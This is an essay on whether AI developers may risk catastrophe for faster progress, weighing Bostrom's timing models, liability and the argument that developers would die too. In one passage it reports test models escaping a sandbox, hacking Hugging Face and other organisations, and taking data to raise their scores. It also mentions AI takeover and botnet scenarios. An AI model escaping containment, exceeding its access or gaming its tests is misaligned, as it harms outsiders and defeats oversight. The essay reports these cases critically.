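# Who May Risk a Catastrophe for Faster AI Progress? The Ethics of Letting Developers Race When They Share the Danger

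## The question and the different ways developers can bear the risk

Leading AI developers, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, say that the technology they build could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They go on building it quickly because they expect very large benefits. The ethical question is whether they may do so when most of the people in danger have no part in the decision. The developers' staff would suffer some of the harm themselves, since they could die with everyone else, lose their money, or be sued for damages. Writers on the subject disagree about how much this shared exposure justifies.

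In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the problem to a taxi ride. A passenger is riding with two close family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no. For someone with forty years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens life by about 146 days on average, far more than the five minutes saved.

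The driver would also die in the crash, but his offer is still terrible. A person's willingness to share a risk with others is therefore poor evidence that the risk is worth taking. The driver also asks first and accepts a refusal.

In August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, Häggström compared the driver with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He thinks three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The stakes are far larger on both sides, with eight billion people at risk instead of four people, and much more to gain than five minutes. And Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion for permission. The point about permission is hard to dispute, but the one about stakes is less secure, because the benefits grow along with the number of lives at risk. In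 *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who need such cures might accept more risk to get them sooner, as a passenger on the way to hospital might accept more risk from the driver.

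### What company leaders have said about catastrophe

Altman made the best-known remark on 12 January 2023, at a venture-capital event in San Francisco. He said the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and the worst case was "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). In the surrounding remarks, which appear in *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he said he saw accidental misuse as the clearest danger and did not expect an AI to wake up and decide to be evil. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that puts the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

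Amodei also put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview, and in September 2025 he told a conference audience that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk has said around 20 percent, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent. These figures do not all measure the same thing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Many people might survive an outcome that Amodei would count as going really badly.

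The warnings became blunter in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 9 September and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Later that month, Altman and Amodei both told world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*).

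Amodei no longer likes to give a single percentage. When CNN asked him about Coxon's post, he answered that the chance of disaster is very low if the industry takes the right path and could exceed 10% if it takes the wrong one, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of ruin. He is right that the odds depend on conduct, but a person who can change the odds is more responsible for the outcome than one who merely rolls the dice. And just as passengers deciding whether to get into a taxi need some estimate of how the driver is likely to drive, people deciding whether to accept the risk from AI need some estimate of how its developers are likely to act.

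In late 2026 the companies are racing and trying to slow down at the same time. Amodei says that progress has been drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many of their own employees doubt that anyone can release them safely, according to more than two dozen sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security. It cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's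 *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Neither company proposes to stop. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it, but they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Governments have been less willing to slow down. President Trump answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

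### Three ways to share the danger

The taxi driver shares the danger by being in the car. AI developers share it in the same way, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too, and each of them would lose as much as anyone else. But they would make up a much smaller share of the deaths. The driver's death would be one of four. If a company employs 8,000 people, their deaths would be one-millionth of eight billion, and the chief executive's alone would be one eight-billionth. According to the shared-fate argument, the public can trust developers with such a risk, or developers even have a right to take it, because they would suffer the same disaster as everyone else. The argument relies on how much each person would lose, while its critics focus on how small a share of the total loss would fall on the people who decide.

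Häggström finds one precedent, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Before the test, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental evidence made further work highly desirable. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite, but the physicists had staked their own lives as well as everyone else's on that argument.

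Developers can also share the danger financially. An accident may wipe out the value of their shares, and a court may order the company to pay the victims. How much of the harm the company can pay for depends on the size of the accident. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Axios reported in September that Anthropic's stock-market listing could value the company at $2 trillion, so in theory it could pay for such a disaster, though its shares would probably collapse on the news. But if courts awarded $1 million for each of ten million deaths, the company would owe $10 trillion, five times its value. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court could award. For such a company, the threat of liability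 stops growing once the harm exceeds what it owns, because it cannot pay any more.

Staff who build and test a new model are exposed to it before anyone else. Häggström, drawing on work by the evaluation group METR, notes that testing a model before its public release already means releasing it to the testers, whom it could manipulate if it had the skill. These staff do bear a risk, but recent accidents have affected other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that the models had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment through a flaw in a service for downloading software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test, and taken information that raised their scores. Days later Anthropic reported that three of its models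 had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face case and the economic damage was minimal, but outsiders bore part of the risk of an internal test they had not been told about. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

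### Disasters with survivors and disasters without

Amodei's botnet would leave survivors who could sue and companies or governments that could pay them. Compensation might come late and fall short, and those who died would get nothing, though their families might. But it could in principle cover much of the loss, and a developer that might have to pay it has a reason to be careful beforehand.

Liability cannot cover any of the harm from extinction, however wealthy the company, because no one would be left to receive compensation or to order it. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including cases in which people survive. If AI systems took lasting control of society, billions of survivors might have a claim to compensation but no institution able to enforce it, so liability would fail as it does after extinction.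 Developers would share in that catastrophe, but they might fare better or worse than other people.

Evidence about ordinary accidents is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a company may have strong financial reasons to prevent a $50 billion accident but no additional financial reason to prevent one that would destroy everything, including the financial system.

### Who decides, who gains and who is in danger

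In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) sorts the people a risk concerns into decision-makers, beneficiaries and those exposed to the danger. One person can hold several roles. The analyst looks for combinations of roles that raise ethical problems, then examines each person's balance of risk and benefit, how risks and benefits are distributed across people, their rights, and who has power over whom.

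Everyone in the taxi has all three roles. The passengers would gain five minutes, they might die, and they help to decide because the driver asks them. If he jumped without asking, they would have the same gain and danger but no say. Someone who pays for an AI service today is in roughly that position. A farmer with no internet access may face only the danger, at least until a new medicine reaches the village. The head of an AI company decides, shares the danger, and stands to gain a fortune and influence on top of whatever everyone gains. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei himself listed AI companies as a tier of risk, citing their data centres, their expertise and their possible influence over millions of users. Developers can share the danger without giving the other people exposed to it any say in the decision.

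Altman has acknowledged that they belong there. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become. Amodei, too, writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Unlike the taxi driver, neither of them waits for the answer before developing the technology further.

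A few terms recur throughout the debate:

- Risk imposition means exposing another person to a chance of harm by one's own choice. A driver who jumps the bridge without asking and lands safely has still imposed a risk.
- An externality is a cost of someone's choice that falls on others and that the chooser does not pay. A factory's smoke is the textbook case. In an extinction that a developer caused, almost the whole loss would be an externality, even though the developer died.
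- Consent is a person's free agreement to run a risk that he or she understands. Collective consent is authorisation by a group through a legitimate procedure such as a vote, and it binds the members who disagreed.

We can also judge a risk ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by what happens to people in each possible outcome. Suppose that one technology gives each of eight billion people an independent 1% chance of death, while another carries a 1% chance of killing all of them together. Ex ante, the two are equivalent, since everyone has a 99% chance of survival and the expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases. Ex post, the independent risks will almost certainly kill about 80 million people and leave more than 7.9 billion to mourn them, compensate their families and carry on. The common risk will probably kill nobody, but if the catastrophe happens,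 there will be no survivors. Someone who cares most about equal treatment may prefer the common risk, since it never sacrifices some people for the rest, while someone who cares about the survival of humanity will prefer the independent ones.

### Where the positions part

Four positions dominate the argument over whether developers may go on:

- Development may proceed even at a high risk, because everyone now alive will otherwise die of age or disease and successful AI could save many of them; the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to dangerous surgery on a patient with a fatal condition.
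- The developers' own stake is a sufficient safeguard, since they would die in the worst disasters and rules on liability and insurance could make them pay for the lesser ones.
- Someone else will build the technology anyway, so a careful developer makes the world safer by staying in the race.
- No one may impose such a risk on people who have not agreed to it, whatever the developers themselves have at stake; the computer scientist Stuart Russell accuses the companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

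One disagreement is about the tolerable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which development may still go on. The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count. A person-affecting view judges a choice by what it does to particular people, in this case those alive now. On that view, extinction would cut short eight billion lives that would have ended within about a century anyway. If the people who would have lived later also count, the loss is many times larger and the threshold falls.

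They also disagree about consent. For a defender of the surgery comparison, a good enough bet may need no further justification, whereas Russell's side holds that even a favourable bet needs the agreement of the people whose lives are at stake. Nothing could ever be done if each of eight billion people held a veto, but it is unclear whether a vote, in one country or in many, could replace their individual agreement.

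The remaining dispute is over how the risks and benefits are distributed. A risk that looks acceptable on average may be a good bet for a seventy-year-old with cancer or a shareholder in an AI company, but a bad one for a healthy child who owns no shares.

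## The case for accepting high risk for the sake of people alive now

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the surgery comparison, used to put safety far ahead of speed. In 2013 he wrote, as Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would have at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. The figure was so large because he counted everyone who might live in the future. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) takes the person-affecting view instead, and finds that people now alive would often gain from superintelligence even if it had a high chance of killing them all.

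In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he called that view only one possible part of a more plausible position. But it gives developers the best argument they could offer the people they endanger, because it appeals only to those people's own interests.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom objects to comparing AI development to Russian roulette. A player who puts the gun down goes on living, but if humanity stopped developing AI, about 170,000 people would still die every day, or 62 million a year.

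He therefore compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The choice depends on how the patient feels about risk, how much he cares about distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

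Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. It could also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. If he is right, every year of delay means tens of millions of deaths that the technology could have prevented, and a government that holds it back is also risking its citizens' lives.

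### How the limit reaches 97%

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

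Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. The average person can then expect (1 − x) · 1,400 more years, so a launch raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 shows that 1 − x must be greater than 0.0286, so x can be as high as about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of death without superintelligence, and m1 is the chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If each yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years make m0 1/40 and m1 1/1,400. If life is equally good before and after, q0 and q1 cancel out and the limit is again 97%.

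If superintelligence failed to stop ageing and only raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

Doubts about the medical benefits alone don't easily overturn the result. Suppose a successful launch had only a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise gave them 60. The average would be 194 years and the limit would still be 79%. But this is also a reason to be suspicious of the argument, since a small chance of an enormous gain can justify almost any gamble. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that earlier generations reasoning this way would have staked everything on a very slim hope of immortality.

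Bostrom writes on his website that it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong version he writes "plausible", which is the better word because the claim depends on medicine that nobody has invented yet.

The model also has only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long life for everyone. Bostrom notes that many people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment would be even higher, perhaps 100% on his assumptions. Several commenters raised the possibility that people might survive in permanent servitude, which would lower the tolerable risk if that would be worse than death.

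### How long to wait for a safer launch

Few people want to rule out superintelligence for ever. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. He therefore goes on to model when to launch it.

It assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the two effects balance, which according to Bostrom's equations happens once the risk has fallen to

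(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the balance point is just under 19%. With a risk of 20% today, the best wait is eight months. With a risk of 50% it is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch goes ahead with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

Faster research lowers the risk at launch. If research halves the risk every year, the balance point is about 3%, and the best waits for the same two starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and an immediate launch is the best choice in the model even at a risk of 95%.

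Bostrom then adds three complications:

- Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40, instead of 35 times as much.
- Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer. Bostrom's main example makes each year twice as good.
- Extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Economists describe this with a measure of risk aversion, usually written γ. Bostrom sets it at 0.26, based on research into how people value length of life.

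The table shows the best waiting time when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good after success | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
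| With extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits in each column are fairly similar, and Bostrom concludes that the complications do not overturn his basic result. They have a much larger effect on the highest acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never launching, which falls from 97% to about 44% with 3% discounting alone, and to about 61% with all three complications. Discounting also matters greatly when safety research is slow. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year and the risk today is 50%, adding the 3% discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The outcome also depends heavily on γ, as do the results of economists who have studied the same trade-off.

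Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. About 200 million people therefore die in the model's first year of delay. The real number is lower because most people alive today are not close to death. On his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, it is 62 million, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in his formula, the eight-month wait in the first row of the table becomes about eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correct wait is somewhat shorter, but it is much closer to ten years than to eight months. The waits in the second and third rows also become longer.

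Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then survive a delay of fifty years, and it might make sense to wait that long for a much safer launch. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. The cures Amodei hopes for would therefore weaken the case for hurrying to superintelligence if less powerful AI could deliver them.

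### Moving fast, then pausing

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it will go fastest just after developers build an AGI (an AI with roughly human-level general ability), because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. Before that, they can only study weaker systems and guess which methods will work on an AGI.

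His multiphase model has one period before AGI exists and another between its creation and its full deployment. In a typical scenario, safety work in the second period reduces the risk by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for one year, 5% a year for the next five, and 2% a year after that. If AGI already exists and deploying it now would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, the combined length of the two fastest stages. By then the risk has fallen to about 10%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is still 1.3 years, but the risk at deployment is about 26%.

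If a decision-maker could also speed up the first period, before AGI is built, it would often be best to do so. Bostrom sums up the advice to build AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally arrive in five years, the risk today is 20%, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until AGI arrives. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings deployment forward by 3.7 years.

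The advice depends on a guess that safety research will suddenly speed up. Bostrom gives reasons for the guess but no data, and the rates of 70% and 25% are his own illustrations. If research didn't speed up, there would be little reason to hurry towards AGI in order to study it. A company would also have to be willing to pause when it had the most valuable product in the world and its competitors were catching up. Bostrom recognises this difficulty. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he says that any lead is only a few months long, and he lists many ways a government-imposed pause could go wrong.

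Anthropic's current delay of at least six weeks is short by the model's standards. Even at Bostrom's fastest rate, six weeks of safety work would remove only about 13% of the risk, lowering a 20% risk to about 17%.

In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and developers run safety tests during the pause. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test, so the tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom adds that the benefit depends on whether the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

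### Other arguments for speed

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom. He thinks people should worry less about extinction, because everyone will die anyway and AGI offers the only plausible escape. Extinction, he writes, is "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". He adds that the dead cannot mind being dead, and that people expose one another to deadly risks whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu.

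But every murder also only brings forward a death that was going to happen. The victim loses the years in between, and if everyone died tomorrow, eight billion people would lose about 40 years each. Decker's point about the dead also undermines his own case, because if death is no loss to the person who dies, curing ageing saves no one from a loss. Bostrom's argument is stronger because he counts years of life lost to extinction the same way as years lost to disease.

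Another defender of speed, writing in the LessWrong discussion, argued that delay harms people. If someone stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, the patient's death would be that person's fault, and the commenter thought the same of a government that holds back AI medicine. Someone else answered that failing to provide a cure is different from causing the disease, since nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before a discovery. The defender of speed has the stronger argument here, because the scientist only stops his own work, while the government stops other people's. But a government may stop a surgeon whose operation endangers everyone else in the hospital. The defender of speed also admitted that the case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, whereas Bostrom's models are meant to work even when it is high.

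### Would people take the bargain?

Häggström's main objection is that real people do not have the preferences that Bostrom's model gives them. He expects that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, let alone 20% or 95%. Many people, including Häggström, also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since old people want more time for their grandchildren while the young want cures for their grandparents. This argument does not cover concern for people not yet born.

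Decker guesses the opposite, that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Neither writer cites a survey, and both may be right, because "some risk" could mean one in a thousand.

Bostrom's own figures partly support Häggström. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The people in his model would also refuse that bet with γ at 0.26, but they would accept it if the prize were a little over two and a half times their remaining life. Someone with 40 years left would risk immediate death for an even chance of living about 102 more, a bet that many real people would surely refuse.

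To show that old people still value their lives, Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged eighty or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that they want to go on living, but it also means that most of them valued their present lives at least eleven-twelfths as much as life in excellent health. Bostrom's main example assumes that life would become twice as good. On this evidence, better health alone would not make life that much better, and the rest of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere.

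A small concern for future generations also changes the result a great deal. Another commenter took the case with a 20% risk and 10% safety progress a year, in which the best wait is eight months and life expectancy is 1,120 years. The commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. They could still expect 1,008 years, but they would wait eleven years before launching, and the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

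Someone could reply that people would accept the gamble if they understood their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism. He rejects paternalism that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone, though he does not reject all paternalism. Doctors sometimes overrule a patient's wishes, but they rarely impose a dangerous treatment on someone able to refuse it.

### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

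The harshest criticism on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. The commenter argued that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is a good bet, then so is a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both cases, but almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could have children and carry on.

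Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The model ignores important matters such as how the years are distributed and whether extra years lose value. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The 97% plan would also produce extreme inequality between the dead and the survivors, which some people object to even when everyone starts with the same chance.

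The first part of the reply is correct, since a policy can raise average life expectancy and still be wrong. But the paper's wording encourages the stronger reading, because its table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk" and its abstract describes high probabilities of catastrophe as often "worth accepting". The commenter added that the later timing model has the same problem, with smaller numbers. If today's risk is 50% and safety work removes 5% of it each year, the best launch date in that model leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies. For average life expectancy, that is equivalent to certainly killing 32% of people for the benefit of the rest.

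The distinction between killing people and allowing progress to continue may help justify a government's decision not to ban AI, but it does little to justify a developer's actions, because the developer builds the system and chooses to switch it on.

### One patient and eight billion

The surgery comparison makes a high risk seem reasonable partly because the patient chooses it for himself. An early critic on LessWrong complained that in Bostrom's models a planner decides when to operate, and the patient's wishes do not count. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can help whoever ought to make it. That is a fair defence of his calculations, but it means they do not settle whether an AI company has the right to act on them. Häggström notes that the paper does not mention consent.

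A closer comparison would be a hospital ward where a single operation will either cure every patient or kill them all. Some patients have a week to live, while others are children with a minor illness who could safely wait for years. Even if the operation would raise the average life expectancy on the ward, a patient who agreed to it would be agreeing on behalf of everyone else, and his consent makes only the risk to himself acceptable.

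Doctors operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die before anyone can ask him. Humanity as a whole is not in that position, because although 170,000 people die each day, the rest can still answer. Asking them would take far less time than some of the delays that are optimal in Bostrom's own models.

A heart patient can also get a second opinion, and the death rates he hears come from many thousands of earlier operations. No one has launched a superintelligence, so there are no such figures for AI, and many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that want to go ahead.

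## The argument that developers would die too

In one online debate about the shared-fate argument, a defender of the AI companies said that Altman and Amodei have families, and that no amount of money would save them from the disasters they warn about. The defender added that even if the two men cared nothing for their families, they would at least care about themselves.

### The king and his vaccine

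The defender illustrated the argument with a story. A king tired of seeing his people die of disease decides to vaccinate all of them by a new method. Many are horrified, because as far as they know, injecting someone with a virus kills them. They form a council of eminent thinkers, who list reasons the vaccine will doom everyone. Other eminent thinkers answer that the council is wrong, and the king goes ahead.

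The defender's opponent objected that nothing in this story would hold the king to account if he behaved badly. The defender therefore changed the story so that the king takes the same vaccine as everyone else and will die too if he has made a mistake with the chemicals.

The opponent wanted the heads of AI companies to debate a serious critic in public, such as a Nobel laureate in their own field. The defender thought the king's injection was a better safeguard, because a chief executive who loses a debate can carry on as before, but he would not survive an AI that kills everyone. The shared-fate argument is attractive because it doesn't rely on the developer's good character or a competent government, and it applies even to extinction, which no court could punish.

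The story supports three claims. The first is that the king will be careful, because a mistake would kill him. The second is that his willingness to take the vaccine is a sign that it is safe, because he has probably seen more evidence than his subjects. The third is that he may decide for everyone, because he asks nobody to run a risk that he won't run himself. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, since a careful king, for example, may still have no right to inject people who refuse.

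### Equal danger, unequal prizes

Sharing the danger surely makes developers more careful than they would be if they were safe from it. But their caution also depends on what they stand to gain.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let a person's present life have a value of 1 and death in a catastrophe a value of 0. If AI succeeds, the person's life will be worth 1 + b, where b is the size of the benefit. If p is the probability of catastrophe, going ahead is better for that person when

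(1 − p) · (1 + b) > 1

which is the same as

p < b / (1 + b)

Suppose that success would make a founder's life a quarter better, through wealth, influence and a place in history. His b is 0.25, and he will accept any risk up to 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An ordinary citizen would get better software and somewhat better medicine, so her b is only 0.02, and her limit is about 2%. Both would die in the catastrophe, and both regard their own death as a total loss. At a risk of 10%, the founder's prospects rise from 1 to 0.9 · 1.25 = 1.125, so he wants to go ahead. The citizen's fall to 0.9 · 1.02 = 0.918, so she wants him to stop. Several of the risk estimates that company leaders have given lie between these two limits.

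The defender was right that families matter. If the founder cares about three relatives as much as himself, and they would gain only as much as ordinary citizens, the average benefit across the four is 0.0775 and his limit drops to about 7%. But if his relatives would gain as much from his success as he would, his limit returns to 20%.

A stronger reply is that the founder's private gains may be small compared with the benefits everyone would share. On Bostrom's assumptions, success would make everyone's remaining life 35 times as long, so b is 34 for both the founder and the citizen. Both would then accept a risk of up to 97%, and the founder's extra 0.25 would barely change his limit. Anyone who expects radical life extension can therefore argue that the founder and the citizen want much the same thing.

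That is a good reply when the choice is between launching now and never launching, but it is weaker when the choice is when to launch. The citizen can get her medicine from whichever company succeeds, while the founder gets his prize only if his own company is first. Suppose that success would double the value of everyone's life, and that the founder's prize would add another 0.25. Waiting a few years would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, but a rival would take the prize. For the founder, launching now is worth 0.9 · 2.25 = 2.03 and waiting is worth 0.95 · 2 = 1.90, so he launches now. For the citizen, launching now is worth 0.9 · 2 = 1.80 and waiting is worth 1.90, so she would rather wait, unless she is old or ill enough to die in the meantime.

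Because their limits differ, safety research can even increase the citizen's risk. The founder refuses to launch at a risk of 30%, so the citizen faces no danger from him. If researchers then find a way to halve the risk to 15%, he launches, and the citizen faces a 15% chance of death.

### How little of the cost the founder bears

Pricing the danger shows how little of it falls on the founder. US regulators assessing a safety rule typically value each death it prevents at over $10 million. At a round $10 million a life, a 1% risk of death costs the founder $100,000. The same risk costs 340 million Americans $34 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. All but the founder's $100,000 is an externality.

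The $34 trillion leaves out the benefits. With b at 0.02, success is worth $200,000 to the citizen, so a 1% risk is worth taking for her too. At 10%, she has a net loss of $820,000, and 340 million people like her lose about $279 trillion, while the founder has a net gain of $1.25 million. The true loss would probably be larger, because regulators derive their figures from very small risks, and people usually demand disproportionately more to accept a big one.

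The same calculation shows how much the founder would spend on safety if he feared only for his own life. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $125,000 to him, which might employ a good engineer for a few months. If he owned 2% of the company, and so paid two cents of every dollar it spent, he would approve spending up to $6.25 million on that cut. To the American public, the same cut would be worth almost $35 trillion. AI companies spend more than $6.25 million on safety, but their founders' fear for their own lives can explain only a small part of it. The rest must come from other motives, such as concern for other people, reputation and the threat of damages.

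Fear of a shared death also deters only people who see the end of humanity as a loss. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book, Soares and Yudkowsky quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by trial and error), asking "is it so bad?" about a takeover in which AI kills everyone. They also describe a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of unfairly favouring humans over digital life. Musk said in June 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Soares and Yudkowsky think only a few people in the field regard extinction as acceptable. But the shared danger may not deter a leading company if one of those people runs it.

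### Whether going ahead is a sign of safety

The defender also found it hard to believe that many people would work so hard on something they expected to kill them. Developers have seen unreleased models and test failures that the public has not. If they are willing to risk their own lives, outsiders could reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than it looks.

How much outsiders can infer from developers' decision to go ahead depends on how much risk the developers would accept. Suppose the citizen knows that the risk is either 1% or 15%, while the founder knows which it is and goes ahead. If he would accept a risk of at most 2%, as she would, she could infer that the risk was 1%. But he would accept up to 20%, so he would go ahead in either case, and she can't infer the risk from his decision.

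She also doesn't need to guess what developers believe, because many of them have said it. In his resignation post, Coxon also wrote that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If senior staff are also the best informed, this is the opposite of what we would expect from the king's story.

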